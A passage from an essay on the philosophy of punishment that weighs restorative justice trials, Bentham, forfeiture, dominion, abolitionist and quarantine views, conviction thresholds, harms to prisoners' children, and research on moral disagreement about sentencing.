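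If a paramedic with the wrong address forced the owner's door and knocked her over, causing the same injuries as the burglar, she would be owed a new door and probably an apology, but she would have no reason to think that he held her in contempt. The burglar did a further kind of damage. To repair it, he must recognise that he wronged her, other people must recognise it too, and he must offer something that expresses his apology. Duff gives punishment the same aims, and concludes that restoration is the proper aim of punishment, not an alternative to it. This sounds absurd if punishment means prison, but less so if it means unpaid work or probation.

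Some legal systems have moved in that direction. Devi (2026) reports in *What would it take to move Restorative Justice from the margins* that Belgium's new criminal code refers explicitly, for the first time, to repairing the damage an offence has caused. In the United States, over 200 prosecutors' offices offer a programme they call restorative, according to Prosecutors Alliance's *Restorative Justice* (2026), which recommends such programmes as an addition to prosecution. Christie would probably have been uneasy about these developments. Wood and Suzuki (2020) suggest in *Are conflicts property?* that conferencing in most English-speaking jurisdictions now raises many of the concerns he had about courts.

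An abolitionist can accept that crimes are wrongs and still resist Duff's conclusion. Christie thought that penal law uses pain to express how wrong an act was, with longer sentences for worse acts. In a conference, people can work out how wrong the act was by talking. If so, the owner can get her censure without further hardship for the offender.

An abolitionist can also deny that the burdens in an agreement are punishment, since the burglar washes the car to get it clean. A useful test is whether the parties would think less of the agreement if he turned out to like washing cars. If so, they wanted him to suffer a little, and the agreement was partly retributive. Otherwise, the burden was incidental.

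The test leaves some awkward cases. Strang and colleagues mention Peter Woolf, a prolific burglar who had nightmares and racing thoughts for years after a long conference in which two of his victims told him how angry they were. Nobody sentenced him to this suffering, but it was worse than many sentences, and a facilitator who has seen such a reaction once can foresee it.

Duff and Allais are right that restoration involves censure, and it usually involves some burden too. But this does not show that the state may impose hardship on someone who refuses to take part, and the encyclopedia entry grants that the argument does not defend Duff's account against its critics. The remaining disagreement is about whether hardship has any value of its own, as it does under the desert principle but not under the repair principle.

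Christie was surprisingly sympathetic to punishment with no further purpose. He compared it to mourning, which people do in person, with feeling, and not in order to achieve anything. He thought that if victims had to inflict pain that way, they would have to ask whether it was right, and the longer they thought about it, the less they would want to inflict it.

### What the trials found

Researchers have tested something close to Christie's prediction. Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The trials covered 1,879 offenders in Canberra, Indianapolis and England. In each trial, both sides agreed to a conference before researchers assigned cases at random, so the comparison group was also willing to take part. The reviewers counted everyone in their assigned group, even if the conference never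 took place.

| What victims reported | Trial | Conference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would harm the offender if they could | Canberra, violent crime | 9% | 45% |
| Wanted to harm the offender | London, burglary | 0% | 5% |
| Received an apology | London, burglary | 96% | 7% |
| Thought the apology sincere | London, burglary | 57% | 7% |
| Expected the same offender to do it to them again | Canberra, both trials | 5% | 18% |
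| Satisfied with how the authorities handled the case | Seven English trials | 72% | 60% |

The differences are large for apologies and for revenge after violence, and modest for satisfaction. They are less reliable than the figures on reoffending, because the researchers randomised cases or offenders and then interviewed whichever victims they could reach. In London they reached victims in 59 per cent of the conference cases and 42 per cent of the others. Victims whose promised conference fell through were among the most dissatisfied. For the frightened owner, the most relevant result may be that robbery and burglary victims in the conference group had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

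The effect on crime was small. Over two years, reoffending was 0.155 standard deviations lower in the conference groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.25. Nine of the ten trials found less reoffending in the conference group, but only one had a statistically significant result by itself. Sherman wrote the initial designs for all ten, which could raise concerns about bias, but independent researchers evaluated eight of them and reported better results than the two that the reviewers analysed themselves.

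This average is hard to apply to the burglar, because the effect differed between violent and property crime and he committed both at once. It was about 0.2 for violent crime and close to zero in the three trials confined to property crime. Among the 186 adult burglars in London, the conference group had 16 per cent fewer reconvictions, a difference that chance could explain. Conferences were followed by more crime in only one trial, which involved young property offenders in Canberra. The reviewers suspect that this result is explained by the effect on the Aboriginal offenders in the trial, which they call "extremely toxic". None of the ten trials covered crimes without an individual victim, such as drunk driving.

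There is also a dispute about whether conferences work in place of ordinary justice or only alongside it. The College of Policing's *Restorative justice conferencing*, a summary for British police, reports a significant fall in reoffending when conferences supplement traditional sanctions and no difference when they stand alone. These findings are accurate as averages, but the finding of no difference rests on the two Canberra trials, which had opposite results. Violent offenders who had a conference instead of a prosecution reoffended much less than those who went to court, and this effect was one of the largest in the review.

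*Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024) reports on the Make-it-Right trial, which randomly assigned 143 people aged 13 to 17 facing felony charges such as burglary or assault to either a restorative justice programme or prosecution. Assignment to the programme cut the probability of rearrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44 per cent, which implies a fall from about 43 per cent to about 24. The reduction persisted four years later. This effect is far bigger than the Campbell average, but it comes from a single small trial with teenagers. The trial is the best evidence so far that a conference can replace prosecution for fairly serious crimes.

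Later reviews mostly reach cautious conclusions. *Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice* (2017) reports a moderate reduction in delinquency overall but smaller effects in randomised studies. Restitution programmes did less well than conferences, a discouraging result for anyone who hoped Barnett's proposal would also cut crime. The largest reductions came from cautioning or diverting young people, often without any repair. The John Howard Society's *Research shows modest advantages for restorative justice*, which summarises a 2023 Canadian meta-analysis of 27 studies, identifies satisfaction as the clearest benefit.

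Self-selection affects all of this research. If a study compares people who chose a conference with people who refused one, the volunteers may do better because they were already sorry. Randomising after consent removes that bias, but the results then apply only to people who would consent. When researchers in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, assigned cases first and asked for consent afterwards, more than half of the cases assigned to a conference never had one. The trials therefore provide little evidence about people who refuse a conference or offenders who deny the crime.

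### What the figures can decide

A judge who accepts the welfare principle should change her mind if the figures change. The current figures give her good reason to offer the owner a meeting, but weaker reason to expect the meeting to keep this particular burglar out of trouble. She also needs to know what effect prison would have had. She can't learn this from most of the trials, because courts rarely imprisoned offenders in either group.

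A judge who accepts the repair principle needs figures on how conferences affect victims. The near-zero effect on reoffending for property crime is no objection to her view, because the burglar would owe the owner repair even if conferences had no effect on reoffending. It would matter more to her if victims usually left with an apology they did not believe, or more frightened than when they arrived, because then the conference would not be repairing anything.

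The desert judge can accept every number in the table and still think that the burglar should go to prison. The evidence removes one reason she might have given, that victims of violence cannot be satisfied without prison, since many who attended a conference no longer wanted to hurt the offender. But she could order the meeting and then impose the three years. The London conferences took place after a guilty plea and before sentencing, and the burglars who attended them were about as likely to go to prison as those who did not. An abolitionist who objected would have to explain why it was not enough that the owner received an apology.

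## Liberty against punishment

A neighbour who locked the burglar in a comfortable room for three years would be committing a serious crime. People normally have a right to go where they like, see their families and keep their money, and a prison sentence deliberately takes much of this away. A judge who sends the burglar to prison therefore owes him an explanation, even if his meeting with the owner was successful. *Punishment* (Bennett and Brownlee, 2016) advises readers to be wary of such explanations, because people who have always lived with punishment may conclude too quickly that they need it.

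According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, punishment may be wrong even if it serves an important function, because it may violate the rights of the person punished. Similarly, a surgeon who took a stranger's kidney without asking might save a life but would still violate the stranger's rights. The liberty principle strictly limits punishment, allowing confinement only to protect other people's liberty. Other philosophers set different limits, and some think punishment is never permissible.

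### Punishment as an evil

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought punishment needed a justification because it hurts. He wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that the law should admit it only to exclude some greater evil. Bentham's *The Rationale of Punishment* lists four kinds of case in which punishment is wrong. It is groundless if nobody did any harm, for instance because the owner had locked herself out and asked the man to force the door. It is inefficacious if it cannot prevent the harm, for instance because he was sleepwalking. It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents, and needless if the harm would stop without it. Suppose again that prison would make the burglar more likely to offend and deter few other people, and that supervision would stop him from offending.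 Three years in prison would then be both unprofitable and needless, however guilty he is.

Bentham also defended proportionate sentences without appealing to desert. If burglary carried the same penalty as murder, a burglar who woke the owner would have little reason to leave a witness alive. Heavier penalties for graver crimes encourage people who are going to commit a crime to choose a lesser one.

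But all these protections depend on results. If ten years in prison for one burglar would frighten enough others to prevent more suffering than it caused, and nothing milder would work, Bentham's principle would require it.

### Framing an innocent man

The same reasoning seems to justify punishing people who have done nothing wrong. In McCloskey's example, a sheriff can prevent a riot only by framing an innocent man, and we can suppose the riot would kill five people. *Innocence Lost* (2017) traces the problem to Bentham's view that punishment is at best a necessary evil. On that view, a utilitarian has no objection to punishing an innocent person when it does enough good.

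J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, accepted this conclusion for cases in which framing someone really would have the best results. His position is consistent, but most people are more certain that the sheriff would be acting wrongly than they are of any theory that would justify his act. Anyone who adjusts principles to cases, as Rawls recommended, would probably give up the theory.

Utilitarians such as the English philosopher R. M. Hare have a subtler reply, in the spirit of Rawls's rule against punishing the innocent. Real sheriffs cannot be certain that a riot will happen or that the framing will stay secret, and a sheriff willing to frame people for good reasons would sometimes do it for bad ones. This is a strong reason to forbid framing altogether, but it makes the wrongness of framing depend on the risk of mistakes. The framed man would surely have grounds to complain even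 if the sheriff had calculated correctly.

Other theorists say that legislators should aim at the best results, while judges should punish only the guilty, and only in proportion to their crimes. Byas argues that this just moves the problem to the legislature. For example, if a mob hated a harmless religious sect, legislators might prevent a massacre by making the sect's meetings a crime. Judges would then punish only people who had broken the law, but the sect's members would be no better off than the framed man.

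Pure consequentialism still has defenders. The American legal scholar Adam Kolber argues in *Punishment for the Greater Good* (2024) that it deals better with present-day incarceration than standard retributivism does. In *Consequentialism About Incarceration* (2025), Sinnott-Armstrong accepts Kolber's main criticisms of retributivism but thinks consequentialism has similar problems, including trouble with uncertainty.

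### Lost rights and new duties

Christopher Heath Wellman, an American philosopher, thinks consequentialists and retributivists have both answered the wrong question. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that no purpose, however important, can make punishment permissible. For him, the question is why punishment does not violate the offender's rights. His answer, according to the Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow Spotlight*, is that punishment is permissible if and only if the wrongdoer has forfeited her rights against it by culpably violating the rights of others, or at least attempting to. On this view the burglar may be punished, but punishing the framed man would be wrong however many people the riot would kill, because he has not forfeited his rights.

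Self-defence makes the idea that wrongdoers forfeit rights plausible. A man who attacks someone without cause loses his right not to be hit, and his victim does not have to show that he deserves the blow. But the right to hit him ends with the attack, whereas a sentence begins long afterwards. A forfeiture theorist has to explain how long a burglar loses his right to liberty, and who may confine him during that time. If he has lost the right against everyone, the homeowner's brother could lock him in a cellar without wronging him. If he has lost it only against the state, the theorist has to explain why, since the rights he violated were the homeowner's.

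Rosebury's objection is more basic. He thinks talk of forfeiture mostly conveys that an offender cannot reasonably complain when others violate the rights he has violated, and this does not show that they are justified. A habitual liar, for example, cannot reasonably complain about being lied to, but the person who lies to him may still be doing wrong. Bell and Wellman argue more narrowly in *Rights Forfeiture theory* that forfeiture explains why hard treatment does not violate a wrongdoer's rights. Their claim survives Rosebury's objection because it allows the reason for imposing hard treatment to come from elsewhere.

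A person might also lose a right by consenting to lose it. The Argentine philosopher Carlos Nino argued in 1983 that a person who breaks the law knowing the penalty has tacitly consented to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two strong objections. If the law punished burglary with death, a burglar who knew this would have consented to be executed. Also, many offenders do not know what penalty they face.

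In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), the British philosopher Victor Tadros argues that wrongdoers incur duties to the people they wrong. The burglar should have left the owner alone. Since he did not, he owes her the next best thing, which includes helping to protect her from other attacks, even if he suffers some harm himself. If punishing him deters other people from attacking her, the state may do it, because it is making him fulfil a duty he already has. This view is close to the repair principle, but it can lead to a prison sentence as well as to a meeting.

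Tadros's view protects the framed man in ordinary circumstances, since he owes the rioters' potential victims nothing special. *Innocence Lost* argues that it fails to protect him in extreme ones. Most people think that even a bystander must accept some hardship to prevent a great enough disaster. If an enforceable duty is what makes punishment permissible, then when the stakes are high enough, the state could punish the bystander on the same grounds as the burglar. Adding forfeiture to the theory might restore the distinction between them, but then forfeiture rather than duty would explain it.

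### Freedom from domination

In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), John Braithwaite, whose theory of shaming influenced restorative justice, and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit proposed dominion as a different aim for the criminal law. A person has dominion if she enjoys liberty securely, as an equal among citizens who all know that it is secure. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him has no dominion, because the master could start interfering tomorrow. Burglary likewise reduces the owner's dominion, beyond any harm to her health and property, because she can no longer count on being safe at home.

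On this view, a court should restore as much dominion as it can while taking as little as possible from the burglar. The state's power also threatens dominion, so officials need a good reason for every increase in severity. Braithwaite and Pettit can therefore answer the sheriff case better than Bentham could. If officials are willing to frame people, nobody's liberty is secure, even that of people who are never framed. Keeping the practice secret would not help, because citizens would still be unsafe without knowing it.

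Critics reply that the innocent man's protection still depends on how much dominion it produces. A riot that terrorised half a city might destroy more dominion than one secret frame-up. The liberty principle has the same gap, because a sheriff could say that he had to take the innocent man's liberty to protect that of the rioters' victims. The principle's supporters need to add that the state may confine someone only because of a threat he himself poses.

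### Abolition in principle

In *The Problem of Punishment*, David Boonin examined the main justifications for punishment and concluded that all of them fail. He would replace punishment with compulsory restitution. His position is more radical than opposition to the death penalty or to American prisons, because it would apply even to a humane system in a just society. Herman Bianchi went further, calling the very thought of one adult having a right to punish another "a gross moral indecency" (quoted in Bennett and Brownlee).

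An argument by elimination works only if it considers every plausible alternative. Theories that fail separately might also succeed together. For example, forfeiture could explain why the state may punish a burglar, and crime prevention could explain why it should. A person may also reasonably be more confident that a court may punish a murderer than that the premises of the case against punishment are true, though an abolitionist would ask how much of that confidence comes from familiarity.

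Brown Coverdale and Wringe suggest in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments* that abolitionists should campaign against incarceration by the state rather than punishment in general. They argue that some restorative practices are forms of punishment, so Boonin may be replacing one kind of punishment with another. Boonin can answer that restitution is not intended to be burdensome, but Brown Coverdale and Wringe think that what matters is whether people experience it as a burden. Their advice suits the liberty principle whichever side is right about the definition, since incarceration restricts a person's liberty far more than a fine or a public condemnation does.

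### Quarantine

Abolitionists still have to say what the state may do about dangerous people. Pereboom and Caruso justify confining them by analogy with quarantine, and the analogy also limits the state's power. A state may not quarantine people for a cold, and it must release carriers who are no longer infectious. It should likewise leave minor offenders at liberty, use the least restrictive measure that works, and release people once they are no longer dangerous. Since on their view nobody deserves to suffer, the state owes the people it confines decent conditions and help to change. It should also deal with the social causes of crime, as public health officials deal with dirty water.

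The burglar would probably get supervised release, but the model sets no end date for confinement. Mary Mallon, a New York cook who carried typhoid without falling ill, spent about 26 years in quarantine because she remained infectious. A prison sentence based on what the burglar deserved would end after three years even if he was still likely to offend, but quarantine would last until his predicted risk of offending fell.

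Pereboom and Caruso can reply that the state must weigh the harm a person threatens against the liberty he would lose, so it could not hold a shoplifter for life. This is a real limit that does not rely on desert, but it depends on predictions of future harm. A man whom experts continue to think violent could remain confined indefinitely after a single assault, and the time he had served would not entitle him to release.

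The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky has a nearly opposite worry. If the people in quarantine deserve no hardship, he argues, the state should compensate them by making their confinement very pleasant, which would be expensive and deter nobody. Defenders of the model can reply that states do not owe luxury to patients in isolation either.

### A harmless guilty man and a dangerous innocent one

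These theories differ on two variations of the burglar's case. In one, an accident the day after the burglary paralyses him, so he will never threaten anyone again. In the other, a man has committed no crime, but a test with a good record indicates that he will probably attack someone within a year.

| View | Guilty but harmless | Innocent but dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Desert principle | Give him the hardship he deserves | He deserves none |
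| Bentham | Punish him only if it deters others enough | Confine him if that prevents more suffering than it causes |
| Wellman | The state may punish him, if it has a good reason | He has forfeited nothing |
| Tadros | He still owes the owner protection, so the state may use him to deter others | He owes no more than any bystander |
| Braithwaite and Pettit | Reassure the owner at the least cost to his liberty | Confine him only if people's liberty would be more secure overall |
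| Boonin | Make him compensate the owner | He owes nothing |
| Pereboom and Caruso | Leave him at liberty | Confine him if the risk is serious and nothing milder works |

The paralysed man's case raises the same question as that of the frail murderer on the island, and it is not a serious problem for the liberty principle. A court could leave the paralysed man at liberty and still condemn what he did, so only someone who wants him to suffer for its own sake would object in principle.

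A dangerous man who has committed no crime is a harder case. People accept quarantine for disease partly because tests for infection are reliable and most isolation is short. A forecast of violence is less reliable, and it concerns something the man has not yet decided to do. If he can still decide against it, locking him up denies him the chance. A supporter of the liberty principle can therefore require a crime before the state confines anyone. Hart valued such a requirement because it lets people avoid the law's coercion by choosing to obey. It also protects them from officials' bad forecasts. The requirement is a principle of fairness and does not imply that criminals deserve to suffer.

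### How sure a court must be

So far the court has known who was guilty. Suppose instead that the burglar denies everything, and that the evidence consists of a partial fingerprint and a hesitant witness. The court could convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Let *p* be the probability that he is guilty, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful acquittal counts as a loss of 1 and a correct verdict as no loss, then:

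- the expected loss from convicting him is (1 − *p*) × *k*;
- the expected loss from acquitting him is *p*;
- so the court should convict only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, which means that *p* must be greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

| How many times worse it is to convict an innocent person (*k*) | Probability of guilt needed to convict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
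| 100 | 0.99 |

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which makes *k* equal to 10. The threshold of 0.91 is 10/11, rounded. If ten guilty defendants and one innocent one can't be told apart on the evidence, convicting them all would punish one innocent person, and acquitting them all would free ten guilty ones. By Blackstone's ratio, these outcomes are equally bad.

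Suppose two jurors agree that the probability of the burglar's guilt is 0.85. The juror who sets *k* at 5 should convict him, because the expected loss is 0.75 from convicting and 0.85 from acquitting. The juror who sets *k* at 10 should acquit him, because the expected loss from convicting rises to 1.5. The jurors agree about the fingerprint and the witness and differ only over *k*. A second witness might raise *p* above 0.91, and then both would convict, but more evidence about the burglary would not settle the value of *k*. A survey could show which ratio people favour, but not which one they ought to use.

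Their moral principles have to supply it. On the welfare principle, *k* depends on how much harm each mistake does. Facts about prisons and reoffending matter only because the principle makes harm relevant. The result need not favour the accused. If the charge were planning a massacre, a wrongful acquittal might be three times as bad as a wrongful conviction. Then *k* would be 1/3 and the threshold 0.25, so the court, reasoning as the sheriff does, should convict some defendants who were probably innocent.

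A forfeiture theorist will set *k* high, since a wrongful conviction violates a right the person has not forfeited. But she cannot make it infinite, because courts would then need certainty and could never convict. If she wants courts to convict anyone, she must accept that they will punish some innocent people, and explain why taking that risk differs from framing someone. Her best answer is probably that the sheriff knows his victim is innocent, while a careful court convicts only people it has strong reason to think guilty.

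On Boonin's view, the calculation has no basis, because it assumes that failing to punish a guilty person is a mistake. If the state should punish nobody, even certainty of guilt would not justify punishment.

The formula also applies to quarantine. If confining a harmless person is ten times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a serious crime, confinement is justified only when the person is more than 91 per cent likely to commit one. Forecasts about individuals rarely come close to that certainty, so a high *k* would mean releasing many people who would be confined under a lower one.

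### The prisoner's family

Even a correct verdict can harm innocent people. If the burglar is guilty and has a four-year-old daughter, the punishment may harm her too. Bentham counted such harm. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* divides the evil of punishment into four branches according to who suffers it, and one covers people connected with the offender.

Imprisoning a parent can substantially harm children. *The intergenerational effects of parental incarceration* (2019), published in *The Economic Journal* in December 2025, uses the random assignment of defendants to judges in Swedish courts. Some judges send people to prison more readily than others, so the study compares families that differed mainly in which judge they got. Imprisoning a parent increased teenage crime and reduced children's education and their employment as adults. The effects were concentrated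 in the most disadvantaged families, where criminal convictions among the children rose by 10 percentage points.

Philosophers have written far more about innocent people in prison than about innocent people outside it whom punishment burdens. In *Punishment's Burdens on the Innocent*, Hoskins (2022; in print 2025) examines five arguments that the burdens on wrongly convicted people are more troubling than those on offenders' innocent dependants. He doubts all five and concludes that the burdens on dependants are no less troubling. If he is right, a juror who would acquit at a 0.85 probability of guilt for fear of imprisoning an innocent man should also worry about the defendant's child, who is certainly innocent.

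Someone might answer that the state only foresees the daughter's suffering and does not intend it. Kolber argues in *Unintentional Punishment* (2012) that a justification of punishment is seriously incomplete if it covers only the intended parts. The Swedish philosopher William Bülow tests the answer against the traditional doctrine of double effect, which permits a foreseen harm if the act is not bad in itself, the intention is good, the harm is not a means to the good, and the good is great enough and there is no better way to reach it. In *When punishment is drifting*, a Stockholm University description of his research, Bülow grants the first three conditions but doubts the last, because it is unclear whether prison prevents enough crime to outweigh the harm to families, and desert does not obviously call for prison in most cases. He concludes that courts should use prison only as a last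 resort, and that prisons owe families such things as guest apartments for long visits.

Bülow and Lars Lindblom have since taken up the child's own claim in *Parental Imprisonment and Children's Right Not to Be Separated from Their Parents* (2025). If children have such a right, Wellman's theory cannot explain why the state may imprison a parent, because the burglar can forfeit his own rights but not his daughter's. Her right might still give way if her father is dangerous, especially to her. But if he would be safe under supervision, a judge who cares about liberty has the daughter's right as a further reason to let him live at home.

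## How much of the disagreement is about facts and how much about principles

Suppose one judge would let a burglar live under supervision at home with his daughter, and another would send him to prison. They may accept the same principle and differ only about whether supervision works. Or they may agree about what each sentence would do, but one may still think he deserves prison. We can't tell from their decisions alone whether they disagree about facts or about principles.

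To separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about principles, philosophers ask whether a moral disagreement would remain if everyone were fully informed, impartial and reasoning well. If it would, they call it radical. Many philosophers who deny that there are moral facts rely on radical disagreement, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists also tend to find it the most troublesome kind. Realists therefore try to show that actual disputes are not radical.

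### How a dispute can fall short

The most familiar shortcoming is a mistaken factual belief that good evidence might correct, such as a wrong prediction of what prison would do to the burglar.

Other disagreements are only apparent, because people are judging different situations. The encyclopedia's example is polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If each society is judging only its own case, the judgements do not conflict, and both may follow from a principle that the societies share. Similarly, a village without a prison might banish a burglar whom a city would lock up, because each protects householders with the means it has.

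Self-interest can also distort people's moral views, since they tend to resist claims that make their own conduct look wrong. Some philosophers think this helps explain why people disagree more in ethics than in subjects where they have less at stake. Prejudice can distort moral views too. If a judge adds a year to the burglar's sentence because of his race, her dispute with a colleague who would not is not evidence of radical disagreement.

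People may also disagree because they have reflected too little. David Brink, one of the Cornell realists, stresses that few people have tried to fit their moral beliefs into a coherent system, as reflective equilibrium requires. A voter who wants prison for burglars may never have compared that view with what she thinks about fraud in her own firm. It is uncertain whether more reflection would lead people to agree. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, concludes that reflective equilibrium probably does not produce the agreement some realists expect. Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, was more hopeful, because people have practised secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time.

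These explanations are easy to abuse. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, points out that a realist who calls her opponents irrational explains nothing if being rational just means having the right moral beliefs. So a desert judge can't explain the disagreement by calling the welfare judge irrational merely for failing to see what burglars deserve. Smyth also doubts that ignorance of facts explains much of the disagreement that should worry realists. He mentions an eighteenth-century crowd that gathered to watch a man's torture and execution, and it is hard to name a fact that would have made everyone leave if they had learned it. But some of them may have been relying on factual beliefs, such as that only terror kept order, or that pain on the scaffold could save the man from worse pain in hell.

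### Deterrence and desert in the death penalty debate

People who argue about the death penalty often disagree about both whether executions prevent murders and whether murderers deserve to die. The first question is factual, but nobody has answered it. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of research and concluded that the studies could not show whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect.

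One way to separate factual from moral disagreement about the death penalty is to ask who would change their mind if everyone agreed about deterrence. Suppose everyone learned that executions prevent no more murders than life imprisonment does. A supporter who had relied only on the welfare principle would lose her reason for preferring executions, while one who thought murderers deserved to die would still have hers. Now suppose everyone learned that each execution saves five lives. An opponent who had thought executions were useless might accept them, but someone who thinks the state may never kill a prisoner would not. If a person would keep the same view in both cases, her disagreement with her opponents about executions does not depend on deterrence, even if she argues about it.

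Many supporters of the death penalty seem to be in this position. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) reports that deterrence was the reason people most often gave for supporting it in several earlier surveys. But when Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross showed supporters evidence that the death penalty does not deter crime, the supporters' attitudes did not change (Ellsworth and Ross, 1983).

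Bias can also prolong the factual dispute. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, descriptions of two studies. One study indicated that executions deter murder, and the other indicated that they do not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and reported that this view had grown stronger. The students still disagreed about deterrence after reading the same evidence, but their disagreement was not radical, because they did not weigh the evidence impartially.

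The question of desert is a better candidate for radical disagreement, but facts matter there too. People who think murderers deserve to die may disagree about whether a particular murderer could control himself. Even people who agree about that may use different scales of punishment, so an opponent of executions can fully accept the desert principle and choose thirty years in prison.

### Whether people's sentences follow their stated reasons

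If people say they want to deter crime but choose sentences on some other basis, correcting their beliefs about deterrence will not change those sentences much. In three experiments with Princeton students, Carlsmith and colleagues tested whether people do this. Each experiment described a crime and varied how blameworthy it was and how much reason there was to make an example of the criminal. Greene used these experiments as part of his evidence against retributivism.

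In the first experiment, 336 students recommended a punishment on a scale from 1 to 7. The crime was usually either embezzlement or the illegal dumping of toxic waste for profit. In some versions it was very difficult to detect, which should raise the penalty if the aim is deterrence. The average punishment was 4.1 in the less blameworthy cases and 5.4 in the more blameworthy ones, but varying the need for deterrence changed it by only about 0.1. In the second experiment, 329 students noticed the information about detection and publicity, but it still had no effect on their sentences.

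In the third experiment, 351 students said they supported both philosophies, rating desert at 5.4 and deterrence at 4.7. When asked how much a company should spend on catching an embezzler and how much on preventing similar crimes, they put prevention well ahead, at 5.5 against 4.2. However, they did not recommend more prevention when the crime was hard to detect. They recommended slightly more prevention when the embezzler was gambling with the money than when he was passing it on to underpaid factory workers overseas.

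Carlsmith and colleagues concluded that people choose sentences based on what offenders deserve, even when they say they favour deterrence. Two other papers support this. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) found that people chose longer sentences for more serious crimes but not for criminals more likely to reoffend. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two studies with nationally representative samples, in which people supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

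The experiments show that these students were not applying deterrence theory, but not quite that they accepted the desert principle. Someone may sincerely want to deter crime without having worked out that the chance of getting caught should affect the sentence. That would be a failure of reflection, which a short lesson in economics might correct. But if she still rejected the conclusion after the lesson, that would show that something other than deterrence mattered to her.

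### Agreement about which crimes are worse

Disagreement about punishment can look deeper than it is if researchers ask only about contested cases. Robinson and Kurzban found in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007) that people largely agree about which common crimes deserve more punishment. They asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of thefts, frauds, assaults and killings, all committed by a man called John, by how much punishment he deserved. In one of the mildest, John leaves an all-you-can-eat buffet with two whole pies for a friend. In one of the most serious, he kidnaps, rapes, tortures and kills an eight-year-old girl.

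*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) measures how far people agree in ranking crimes using Kendall's W, which is 0 if their rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. To calculate W, researchers add up the ranks that each crime receives, then divide the spread of these totals by the spread they would have if everyone agreed. The result was 0.95, about what researchers get when they ask people to compare the brightness of groups of spots. W was 0.52 for travel magazine readers who ranked eight destinations, and only 0.095 for economists who ranked the top 20 journals in their own field.

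In a second study, people ranked 12 more controversial cases, including drunk driving, drug offences, prostitution and late abortion, and their agreement broke down. The law professor Orin Kerr reviewed both studies in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, and concluded that reformers will probably have to treat people's views of the common crimes as settled.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010), in *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, attacked what they called "punishment naturalism", the view that people share detailed intuitions about most crimes and that evolution best explains this. (This is a claim about psychology and has little to do with naturalistic ethics.) They argued that many studies show deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. In their reply, *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) denied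 having claimed so much. They said that people agree only on a core of cases and only on how to rank them by blame, and that evolution is one possible explanation. They said they had produced this agreement by building their case descriptions from principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as that hurting a person is worse than damaging property. They expected less agreement if John, the thief in one description, stole the ashes of the car owner's father instead of a clock radio.

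This admission makes the figure of 0.95 less surprising. People who agree that injuries are worse than thefts, and that deliberate harm is worse than careless harm, will give almost the same ranking to cases that differ mainly in these ways. In *A Core of Agreement* (2010), Braman and colleagues replied that people may judge crimes with largely universal mental mechanisms and still reach conclusions that vary a great deal between cultural groups. Even so, Robinson and Kurzban established that there is some agreement in this area, where legal theorists had often written as though there was none.

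Agreement about the order also does not show that people share principles. A retributivist ranks murder above burglary because murder is a worse wrong, while Bentham did so partly to give burglars a reason not to kill. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) tested the reasons behind the ranking by giving 530 people 12 of the descriptions, in pairs. About half read the original versions. The others read versions that added a fact about the offender to six of the descriptions, usually one relevant to whether he would offend again.

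| Offender, and the one he was compared with | Added fact | Thought he should get more punishment, without the fact | With the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt thief, against the pie thief | He apologises and pays | 94% | 59% |
| Drill thief, against a microwave thief | He has served time for a similar theft | 25% | 81% |
| Man who assaults someone at a station, against a robber who beats his victim | He vows to do it again | 20% | 52% |
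| Man who burns a woman to death, against the killer of the child | He is a psychopath | 9% | 11% |

Information about the future changed people's judgements of minor and moderate crimes, but hardly affected their judgements of the worst killings. This conflicts with the finding that likely reoffending makes no difference to sentences. One reason may be that an apology or an earlier conviction also affects what people think of someone's character, so a retributivist could respond to either one too. Agreement within each group remained high (W = 0.84 for the original versions and 0.82 for the altered ones).

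Agreement disappeared when Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked for actual sentences. About 95 per cent of the answers fell between no punishment and four years for the pies, and between two weeks in prison and the death penalty for a case in which a baby died in a car. Everyone in a group had read the same facts, so different information about the case can't explain the spread. Some of it may come from haste, or from details that people imagined. But much of it probably arises because the desert principle doesn't provide a scale for sentences. Robinson thinks this matters little, because a society can choose its maximum penalty and use the ranking to set the other sentences. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein reply that the public is more likely to notice and resent a particular sentence than a fault in the ranking.

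### The Hopi, the American South and ten societies

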